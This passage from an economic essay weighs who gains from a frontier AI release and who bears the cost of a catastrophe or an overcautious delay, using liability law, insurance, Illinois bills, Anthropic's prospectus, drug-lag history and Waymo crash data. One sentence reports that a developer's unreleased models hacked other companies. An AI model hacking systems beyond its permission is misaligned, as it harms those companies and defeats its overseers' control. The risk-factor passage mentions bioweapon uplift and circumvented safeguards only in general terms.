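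This missing number could change the answer a great deal, so the table shows what Anthropic's share of the gain would be for different amounts of customer surplus. The middle column uses the company's 15 percent adjusted profit. The right-hand column treats training costs as already spent and assumes, for illustration, that running and selling the model costs half of revenue.

| Customers' surplus per $100 spent | Share if the developer keeps $15 | Share if the developer keeps $50 |
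|---|---|---|
| $25 | 38% | 67% |
| $100 | 13% | 33% |
| $400 | 4% | 11% |

The right-hand column applies to a decision about a finished model. Under that column's assumption, the developer gets most of the gain only if its customers gain less than $50 for every $100 they spend. A customer who barely finds the model worth buying could gain that little, but this seems unlikely on average for a product whose sales rose twelvefold in a year.

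These percentages count only what the company keeps, but suppliers' profits also go to insiders. If $20 of each $100 became profit for chip and cloud companies, insiders' share in the middle row would rise from 13 to 26 percent.

Share prices suggest that investors expect developers to do much better than past innovators. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its offering, by Mowshowitz's count, and the offering and accompanying investment added $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At the early December price, the company was worth about $1.9 trillion more than investors had put in. That excess is roughly the present value of the above-normal profits they expect. If it were 2.2 percent of the total gain, the share past innovators kept, this one company's models would have to be worth $88 trillion to the world.

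A benefit of $183 billion a year to American users is worth about $2.6 trillion today at Nordhaus's growth and discount rates. Anthropic's investors therefore expect to gain nearly three quarters as much as American users gain from all chatbots. This comparison overstates investors' relative gain, because it leaves out the benefits to businesses and to users abroad and assumes that users' benefits grow by only 3 percent a year. Still, investors seem to expect developers to keep more than a few percent of the value.

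Investors may misjudge how much of a model's value its developer can keep, as investors in internet companies did in the late 1990s. Nordhaus calculated that if those companies could capture 90 percent of the gains from their innovations, their value should have risen by about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. At a more realistic 7 percent, it should have risen by about $410 billion. The $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was most recently seeking, according to EconoTimes, depends on a similar guess about how much a developer can keep.

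### What easy switching does to the developer's share

Egan and colleagues give the best evidence so far that consumers will keep a large part of the gain. Their records cover 174 million consumers and 114 billion card transactions. Nearly everyone who pays for AI has a basic plan costing $30 a month or less. Only 20 to 45 percent of a provider's subscribers are still paying a year later, and more people switch when a major new model comes out. Business software companies typically retain 91 percent of their revenue from existing customers over a year (Lisa 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*), though revenue retention and subscriber retention aren't strictly comparable.

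The researchers used these patterns to estimate how consumers choose between services. Some people value AI much more than others, but few strongly prefer a particular provider. As models have become more capable and more alike, people who already have access to one gain less from adding a second. A provider that raises its price therefore loses customers quickly. Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers will get a large share of the gain unless one provider's models become much better than the rest.

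The Stanford survey supports the same conclusion, since users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude put similar values on AI. But neither study covers businesses, which may be less willing to switch models. Businesses that were Anthropic customers a year ago now spend about nine times as much with it. This could be because they are locked in, or just because they have found more uses for the models. Anthropic does face some pressure on prices. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before.

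Easy switching keeps developers' share of the total gain from AI small, but it can make a developer's share of the gain from a *single release* very large. Suppose a developer's new model is worth $100 to a user, and a competitor offers one worth $95 for $20, which just covers its costs. The user gains $75 from the competitor's model. If the new model also costs $20 to provide, its developer can charge just under $25, and the user still gains only about $75. The release adds $5 of value, and almost all of it goes to the developer.

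The Stanford survey covers the loss of every AI tool at once, so it is most relevant to an industry-wide delay. When one company withholds one model, its customers can use something else, so the value to be divided is only what that model would have added. The developer could take most of that smaller gain even if users kept 95 percent of the benefit from AI in general.

A developer's share of the gain from AI as a whole would rise if its models became much better than its competitors' and stayed that way. It might also rise if switching became harder. Lisa reports that Google has begun connecting its Gemini chatbot to users' email, photos and search history. Someone who relies on those connections would lose them by switching to another chatbot. Cheaper computing would also raise the developer's share, largely at its suppliers' expense. Cheap open models, which anyone can download and run,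 tend to lower that share, though Carollo and colleagues report that few Americans use them so far.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a single AI supplier with market power. The supplier typically charges businesses both for access and for each use. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other to compensate, so a government would have to regulate both to let customers keep more of the gain. The fees also do harm beyond the money the supplier collects, because usage fees raise customers' costs and access fees keep some businesses out of the market.

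A dominant developer may gain power as well as money, and the estimates above don't include that power. Korinek and Vipra warn that with much more capable AI, a concentrated market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power.

### Small shares and large fortunes

A small share of a large total can make individual owners very rich. The average user in the Stanford survey gains about $1,500 a year, and the median user about $140. An employee with 100,000 Anthropic shares held stock worth $12.2 million in early December, about what 8,000 average users gain in a year.

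Among owners, the very large gains go to founders, early employees and early investors, who got their shares when the company was worth far less. Someone who bought ten shares in the offering had made $391 by December 3, less than the average user gains in a year.

The people with the most control over a release may not have the largest financial stake in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives its seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits. A founder's financial gain from a release depends on how many ordinary shares he or she holds. That personal stake may affect the founder's judgment more than the company's share of the model's total value worldwide.

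### Workers who lose from a safe release

A safe model can still put people out of work. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $50,000 a year and replaces her with a model that costs $10,000 a year. The insurer or its customers gain $40,000, the developer and its suppliers receive $10,000, and the claims handler loses her $50,000 salary until she finds other work. These amounts cancel out, so society gains only if she uses the freed time to produce something of value elsewhere. The Stanford figure doesn't subtract losses like hers, and it could even increase if she uses a chatbot to look for work.

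Carollo and colleagues find that AI has so far had only small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole, with some evidence of effects on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the change to come later. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, cheap AI can first push down displaced workers' real wages, and those workers can lose again if the supplier then uses its market power to raise its prices.

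## How much of a catastrophe's cost returns to the developer

No AI model has yet caused a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, so the share of the loss a developer would bear has to be worked out from the ways the loss could reach it. Suppose the biology model helps somebody start an outbreak. Victims can sue the developer, though its insurer may pay some of the damages. Investors can sell its shares, customers can leave, and the government can fine it or stop it from selling the model. Each of these returns some of the cost to the developer, but any of them can fail.

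### What victims can win in court

A woman whose husband died in the outbreak would usually have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness led to his death. The second is hard to prove because the attacker probably also used textbooks, laboratory equipment and his own training. She would have to show that without the model he would have failed or done less damage. The best evidence is the record of his conversations with the model, which the developer holds. If he ran a downloaded copy on his own computer, there may be no record.

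A plaintiff suing the developer may also lose because someone else committed the crime. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of responsibility, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should answer for misuse of their systems as nuclear operators do. A nuclear operator is liable for harm done by third parties if its own security was inadequate.

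A developer may not avoid liability by showing that its competitors were just as careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one either, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and held that the tug's owner had breached its duty of care.

American courts generally don't compensate purely financial losses, such as a restaurant's lost trade during a lockdown, and such losses can make up a large part of the cost of an outbreak. A victim abroad needs a court that will hear the case and a judgment that can be enforced where the developer keeps its money.

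The lawsuits so far are much simpler than one over a catastrophe would be. The plaintiffs can point to particular words that a model produced, and the developers can afford to lose. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million over AI-generated content, according to The Decoder.

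### The most a developer can pay

Even victims who win can't collect more than the developer has. If *L* is the total loss and *A* is the developer's recoverable assets, including any insurance, then at most

legal loss share = min(*L*, *A*) / *L*

where min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of the two amounts. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives two past disasters as reference points: Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

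| Recoverable assets | Share of a $125 billion loss | Share of a $16 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 80% | 0.6% |
| $500 billion | 100% | 3.1% |
| $2.2 trillion | 100% | 14% |

A developer with $100 billion could pay for most of the damage from a hurricane like Katrina but almost none of the damage from a pandemic. Once the loss exceeds the developer's assets, further damage costs it nothing. Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof. Friedman points out that this leaves victims without full compensation and gives the developer no financial reason to prevent the damage it couldn't pay for.

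The percentages assume that victims always win. If they had a 30 percent chance of winning, the developer in the top row would expect to pay 24 percent of the smaller loss and 0.2 percent of the larger one.

The $2.2 trillion in the bottom row is roughly what Anthropic was worth on the stock market in early December 2026, but Anthropic doesn't have that much money. A company's market value is what investors will pay for a claim on its future profits. To turn that value into money for victims, the company would have to borrow, sell new shares or sell itself just after its model had caused a catastrophe. By then customers might have left and the government might have banned the model. New investors would also know that their money was going straight to the victims.

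The relevant value is therefore the company's value *after* the disaster. If a $2 trillion company lost 95 percent of its value, it would be worth $100 billion, the same as in the top row. A $1 trillion company that lost the same fraction would be worth $50 billion.

Victims may have to share even that with other creditors. Anthropic's suppliers, for example, could claim compensation if the company broke its $895 billion of spending commitments. Suppose $100 billion is left, victims are owed $125 billion and suppliers claim another $125 billion. If both groups rank equally in bankruptcy, the victims get $50 billion, or 40 percent of what they are owed. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would be paid first.

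Victims generally can't recover the rest from shareholders, because limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested. An early investor who sold before the outbreak keeps the proceeds.

### What owners lose when victims go unpaid

Shareholders can lose far more than the company pays in damages. At Anthropic's early December value, a 6 percent fall in the share price would cost them about $130 billion, slightly more than the whole cost of Hurricane Katrina. Part of that wouldn't be a loss to society, because customers who left would take their money to a competitor, but shareholders would still lose all of it. For disasters of this size, fear of a fall in the share price could make a developer as careful as full liability would, or even more careful than is best for society.

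This effect is also limited, because shareholders can't lose more than the $2.2 trillion their shares are worth. Unless they die in the outbreak themselves, they can bear at most about 14 percent of a $16 trillion loss. That is close to one estimate of Anthropic's share of the gains, 13 percent, which is based on customers gaining $100 for every $100 they spend. If the disaster were ten times as costly, shareholders could bear at most about 1.4 percent of the loss.

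Shareholders will lose that much only if customers leave or the government steps in. Egan and colleagues found that consumers switch easily between AI services, so a developer could lose them quickly. But people who are happy with a model may keep using it after it has harmed somebody else. A drug company might disapprove of the outbreak and still want the best model for its research. And if nobody can tell which model the attacker used, customers have no reason to leave any particular developer.

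Some evidence suggests that investors can be forgiving too. In November they still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, even though its unreleased models had hacked other companies that summer. These incidents did far less damage than an outbreak would, so they are weak evidence of how investors would react to one, but they suggest that a warning sign alone may cost a developer little.

A government can act without proving which death the model caused. If it orders a developer to stop selling a model, the owners lose future profits, but the victims receive nothing. A fine can leave victims worse off by using up money that would otherwise have gone to them. After a large disaster, a government might also restrict every frontier model, which would hurt careful developers as well as the one responsible.

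### Insurance and the new exclusions

Insurance adds to the money available for victims. It can also make developers pay for risk in advance, if insurers charge careless companies more. But according to AI Frontiers, the market can't currently insure developers against liability for extreme AI catastrophes. Insurers normally set prices using a long record of past claims, which AI doesn't have, and a single catastrophe could cost more than any one insurer could pay. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

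Insurers are also removing cover for AI from ordinary business policies. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley all asked American regulators for permission to exclude it. In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms used by much of the American insurance industry, introduced an optional exclusion for losses arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). One of its forms removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)).

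By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to a report by The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

Insurers have no common standard yet for how policies treat AI. According to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, most insurers' policies in September still neither covered nor excluded AI explicitly, which leaves room for disputes over whether a policy applies. In October the head of Marsh, an insurance broker, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). According to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered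 for AI*, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by mid-November, and most affected businesses hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

Most of these businesses use AI rather than develop it, so the exclusions mainly change who pays for smaller accidents. If a building collapses because an engineering firm relied on a model's faulty calculation, and the firm's insurance excludes the claim, the firm pays until it runs out of money. The victims bear the rest unless they can recover it from the developer. The exclusions therefore give victims more reason to sue the developer, but don't make those suits easier to win.

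### Two bills in Illinois

As of April 2026, no federal law settled who pays for an AI disaster (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The question therefore fell largely to the states, and the Illinois legislature considered two very different bills that year.

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded developers from liability for a "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not have been liable if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had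 published a report on its tests. It could also have qualified by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency.

Under SB 3444, ordinary carelessness would no longer have been enough to win damages for critical harm from a developer that met these conditions. Suppose such a developer carelessly helped somebody carry out a biological attack. The victims' families could have sued for negligence if the attack killed 90 people and injured nobody else, but not if it killed 100. The share of losses a developer is legally liable for already falls as a disaster grows, and the bill would have cut it to zero once the harm became critical.

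The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limits the nuclear industry's liability, but unlike SB 3444, it provides a fund for victims. It sets the cap at the maximum insurance available to the industry, so victims of an accident can count on that much money being available quickly.

OpenAI supported the bill, saying the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. It also argued for federal rules over a patchwork of state ones. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that intent or recklessness isn't a common legal standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Both comments appear in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

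In May OpenAI backed away from the shield, telling the Illinois Senate that it did not support that provision and that people had mistaken its silence for an endorsement, according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). A week later, on May 22, the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

Anthropic backed the other bill, SB 3261. Munis says it would have set up a system for reporting incidents, required developers to publish safety plans, and made them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. It became the basis of SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

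Illinois's new law requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to have an independent audit every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). California and New York already had similar laws, but without compulsory audits (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). These requirements apply before a disaster and don't determine who pays after one. They could still affect who pays, because an audit showing that a developer had ignored its own safety plan would help victims prove carelessness, while a clean audit would help the developer.

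### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to describe the risks to investors. Anthropic published its description on October 26, 2026, and by Nolan's count it took up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes at length some unusual warnings from the filing. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company were concerned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. It said its own safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around them. It also said its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help somebody trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

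The warnings could change Anthropic's share of the loss. An investor who has read them will struggle to claim later that the company hid the danger. But having told investors that its models could help with biological weapons, Anthropic would also find it harder to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen a biological attack. It seems to have thought of this, because it also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

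That last quotation comes from Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the filing describes harms only as they might become costs to Anthropic and doesn't count the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and points to a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, and a Kenyan content moderator whose job was to label traumatic material.

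Chakravorti himself says that a prospectus exists to inform investors, and he traces it back to the railway manias. Investors need to know how much of a disaster's cost would fall on the company, and leaving out the rest doesn't make the document dishonest. His examples also don't involve Anthropic's models, so it isn't clear that a statement by Anthropic should have included them.

A better argument for him is that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with those of the public. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. A public risk statement would fit in that report. For a given disaster, the statement would estimate the total loss, *L*, while the prospectus covers the part that reaches Anthropic. Outsiders would bear the difference.

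### Who is responsible and who is exposed

No developer has published an estimate of how much of a catastrophe's cost it would bear, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries a related question. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

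The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

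| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with current practices | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under current practices. With precautions, they still put five above 10 percent and all 24 at 5 percent or more.

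Experts also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how responsible they are for dealing with each risk and how vulnerable they are to it. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 4 or 5 for responsibility, as did governments and other regulators. AI users and the public scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk, but the public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. The companies that supply computing and data were the least vulnerable group, with a typical score of 2.

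These results support the claim that outsiders would suffer more than developers, but they don't show what share of the loss would fall on developers. A score of 4 doesn't mean twice the loss of a score of 2. The scores describe how badly a risk would affect each group, without adding up the losses of everyone in it. If a developer and a member of the public each lost everything they had, both could score 5, even though the public includes billions of people.

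The probabilities also need caution. The researchers acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The catastrophic level also ranges from $100 billion, a little below the cost of Katrina, to beyond $10 trillion. A large developer might be able to pay most of the cost at the low end, but no developer could at the high end. A 21 percent chance of catastrophe therefore doesn't show how likely a disaster is to cost more than a developer can pay.

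### Two ways to raise the loss share

Friedman proposes "shared residual liability" to deal with judgment-proof developers. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula that might use their computing power, the size of their models and their AI revenue. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies that fail.

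Suppose five equally risky developers each have $100 billion, and one causes a $300 billion disaster. Without the scheme, it pays $100 billion and the victims bear the rest of the loss. If the scheme is in place, the other four developers pay $50 billion each, so the victims recover everything. The developer at fault still pays only a third of the loss, but its competitors have a strong reason to make sure it is careful. Friedman expects them to check on one another and share safety tools, perhaps with an exemption from competition law.

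The five companies would raise at most $500 billion for a $16 trillion disaster, or 3.1 percent of its cost. They might raise much less, because an AI catastrophe could destroy the value of all five at once. Friedman concedes that the scheme also does nothing if courts never find the first developer liable.

Making other developers share the loss could even reduce how much the developer at fault pays. Friedman's simplest version makes that company use up all its money before the others pay. But he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt useful safety work or leave the company's technology with somebody worse, so he considers letting the others pay sooner. If they paid everything after the first $50 billion, the company at fault would bear a sixth of the $300 billion loss instead of a third. To correct this, he suggests treating the others' payments as loans that the company must repay.

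In the AI Frontiers proposal for catastrophe bonds, investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the fund goes towards the damage, and the investors lose that money. Otherwise they get it all back. The developer's interest payments would depend on an independent rating of its safety, so a careless developer would pay more every year, even if nothing went wrong.

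The bond has to define in advance what counts as a catastrophe. Tying payment to a court's award of damages would be accurate but slow. Tying it to a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the payment might not match the actual harm.

AI Frontiers estimates that investors would want 10 to 14 percent interest a year, although they would expect to lose only 2 percent. This is partly because nobody knows the true risk, and partly because an AI catastrophe would probably also bring down AI shares, so investors could lose on both at once. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund would hold between $350 million and $500 million. Even the larger amount would cover only 0.4 percent of the damage from a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina.

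A fund covering the full $125 billion would cost $12.5 billion to $17.5 billion a year at the same interest rates, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The fund would still pay for less than 1 percent of a $16 trillion pandemic.

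## How the cost of a false alarm spreads

When a developer holds back a safe model, its customers can use something else, so they lose only the difference. The total cost to society is roughly

cost of a false alarm = *v* × *n* × *t* + *D*

where *v* is how much more the withheld model is worth to a user each month than the best alternative, after subtracting what each costs to supply. The number of users is *n*, the delay in months is *t*, and *D* is the cost of discoveries that arrive later because of the delay. If a rival releases an equally good model halfway through, *v* drops to zero and the first part of the cost stops growing.

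Who loses also depends on the alternative. In the earlier example, a new model is worth $100 a month to each user and a rival's model is worth $95, and each costs $20 a month to supply. Suppose a million people would use the new model. Older models worth $60, which also cost $20 to supply, stay on sale, and competition keeps the price of every model except the best at cost. The table shows what a three-month delay would cost. In the bottom row, the developer has no competition and would have charged $50.

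| Situation | Users lose | Developer loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer waits while the rival sells its $95 model | almost nothing | $15 million | $15 million |
| Every developer waits, which leaves the older models | $105 million | $15 million | $120 million |
| One developer waits, and nothing else does the job | $150 million | $90 million | $240 million |

The counterclaim fails in the top row, where the developer bears almost the whole cost of its own caution, but holds in the middle row, where users bear seven-eighths of the cost because competition would have passed most of the improvement on to them. So outsiders have much more to lose from an order or agreement that delays the whole industry than from one company's decision to wait.

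The developer may also permanently lose subscribers to a rival, so a delay can be very expensive for the company even when it barely harms the public.

None of these figures includes *D*, which could be far larger. Suppose the biology model would have led researchers to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, and the delay makes that drug three months late. About 2,500 people die who would have lived. Even at $1 million a life, much less than American regulators use, that is $2.5 billion, or ten times the largest total in the table. The developer would bear hardly any of that cost. The counterclaim depends mainly on *D*, which is also the hardest part to estimate, because the researchers might have found the drug anyway with a rival's model.

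### What patients lost after 1962

The best-known attempt to measure the harm done by caution concerns medicines. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in many countries. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market because she thought the testing was inadequate. But doctors had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and American women who took them early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities. Congress responded in 1962 with amendments that required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. One company submitted a 27-page report to market a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for another drug in 1968.

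In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman examined whether consumers had gained from the amendments. According to *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977), he reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, the doctors would have stopped as they saw poor results, and demand for a new drug would have dropped within a few years. He compared demand shortly after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, even for drugs launched before 1962. He concluded that there had been little waste for the amendments to prevent.

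He also found that fewer new drugs were appearing and that demand for them was weaker, which he attributed to limits on what manufacturers could tell doctors. He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information, and another $50 million because weaker competition raised prices, for a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year. This is evidence that patients bear some of the losses from delay, but it doesn't show what share they bear, since the total leaves out manufacturers' losses.

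Peltzman worked with totals and avoided judging particular drugs, but the pharmacologist William Wardell did judge them. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the drugs that reached each market between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Wardell concluded that Britain had gained more from getting useful drugs sooner than it had lost through side effects.

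This "drug lag" persisted. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, counted 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. Britain was ahead by an average of 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 2.9 years for cancer drugs, but by less than a year for drugs against infections.

The FDA cleared nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping drug, in 1971, five years after it went on sale in Britain. Econlib reports an estimate by Wardell that more than 3,700 Americans may have died in the meantime from less safe drugs. Americans could already get other sleeping pills, so all the harm from the delay came from how much more dangerous those pills were.

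The FDA rejected all this at Senate hearings in 1973. Its officials said that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and the number of *important* new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier fall, and he replied that the FDA's list of important drugs was highly subjective. The senators had a better objection, that doctors often prescribe badly. Peltzman used doctors' demand to measure what patients gain in all his dollar figures, so if doctors choose poorly, the figures could be wrong in either direction.

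Senator Gaylord Nelson, who ran the hearings, asked an FDA official whether Americans lacked any significant drug for which they had no "viable alternative". The official knew of none, but Britain had two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, that Americans couldn't get. Some patients with asthma or heart failure for whom the similar drug sold in the United States was unsuitable could have taken the British ones. For most patients *v* was therefore close to zero, but for a few it was large. Seidman adds in a note that other side effects of the two drugs were discovered only after Britain had introduced them, so the example also illustrates the risk of going first.

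In 1974 the FDA conceded that some drugs available abroad offered modest gains in effectiveness, safety and convenience. This confirmed that the US lagged behind other countries, but not how much harm the lag did. An economist on the staff of a government review panel concluded that the available evidence did not allow a firm judgment of the amendments' overall effect on consumers.

One reason is that a few products can outweigh all the others. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent study of drug regulation, found that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Vaccines in a pandemic have a very large *n* and no close substitute. Approving a drug can also do great harm. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, because it caused heart attacks. By some estimates, the heart attacks killed tens of thousands of Americans, many times the number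 of deaths that Wardell attributed to the delay of nitrazepam.

### Driverless cars, predicted and measured

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, estimated how delaying the sale of driverless cars would affect future road deaths in the United States. They compared a policy that allows sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with stricter policies that require them to be 75 or 90 percent safer. They used a computer model to project deaths under 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly people would buy the cars, how quickly the cars would improve and how much people would drive.

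RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and take 40 years to reach 80 percent of all miles driven. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years. They save only 580,000 lives by 2070, so the 20-year wait results in about 520,000 more deaths.

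Kalra and Groves found that waiting to release self-driving cars didn't save lives in the long run under any assumptions they tried. At best, waiting made little difference, and only if the cars improved quickly without much time on the road, which the researchers thought implausible.

The result depends on knowing that the first cars on sale are safer than human drivers. If they are, almost any delay is a false alarm, and the study doesn't address how many dangerous cars a looser rule would let through. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to check a car's safety before wide use. It also disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, but said this had not influenced the work.

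Kalra didn't recommend releasing cars as soon as they were safer than the average driver. She worried that one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry and lead to more deaths than caution would. Groves told Transport Topics, in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, that deaths the public wasn't ready for might put the technology "on ice for 20 years". An early miss can therefore lead to a long false alarm, during which cars that would save lives are kept off the road.

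Nine years later, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has published results from real streets. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the full distance. If a ban moved a million miles of city driving from Waymo back to people, it would cause about three extra injury crashes.

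Many of the people who benefit from Waymo never paid it anything. Of the 841 crashes that Waymo avoided, 179 would have injured pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and many of the rest would have involved other people's cars. Bystanders can therefore lose a great deal from delay, at least when the benefit is safety.

These are the company's own figures, but an independent study found similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars were in 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent overall but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

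### California's freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

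ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo can return to the state's freeways once it gives sufficient evidence that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely. The company pointed out that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) explains that it nevertheless stopped using freeways in all five areas where its cars had driven on them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It had already paused freeway rides in May to improve how its cars dealt with construction zones.

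Waymo's 82 percent figure covers only surface streets, so it can't show whether the ban is a false alarm. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The figure may not apply to freeways, because nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were collisions at intersections, which freeways don't have. For rear-end crashes, which are common on freeways, the reduction was 48 percent.

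Even if Waymo turns out to be safer than human drivers on freeways, workers in a construction zone might face more danger and get very little of the benefit, while everyone else is safer. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) raises the same problem with cyclists, since society might not accept a fall in total deaths if more cyclists died.

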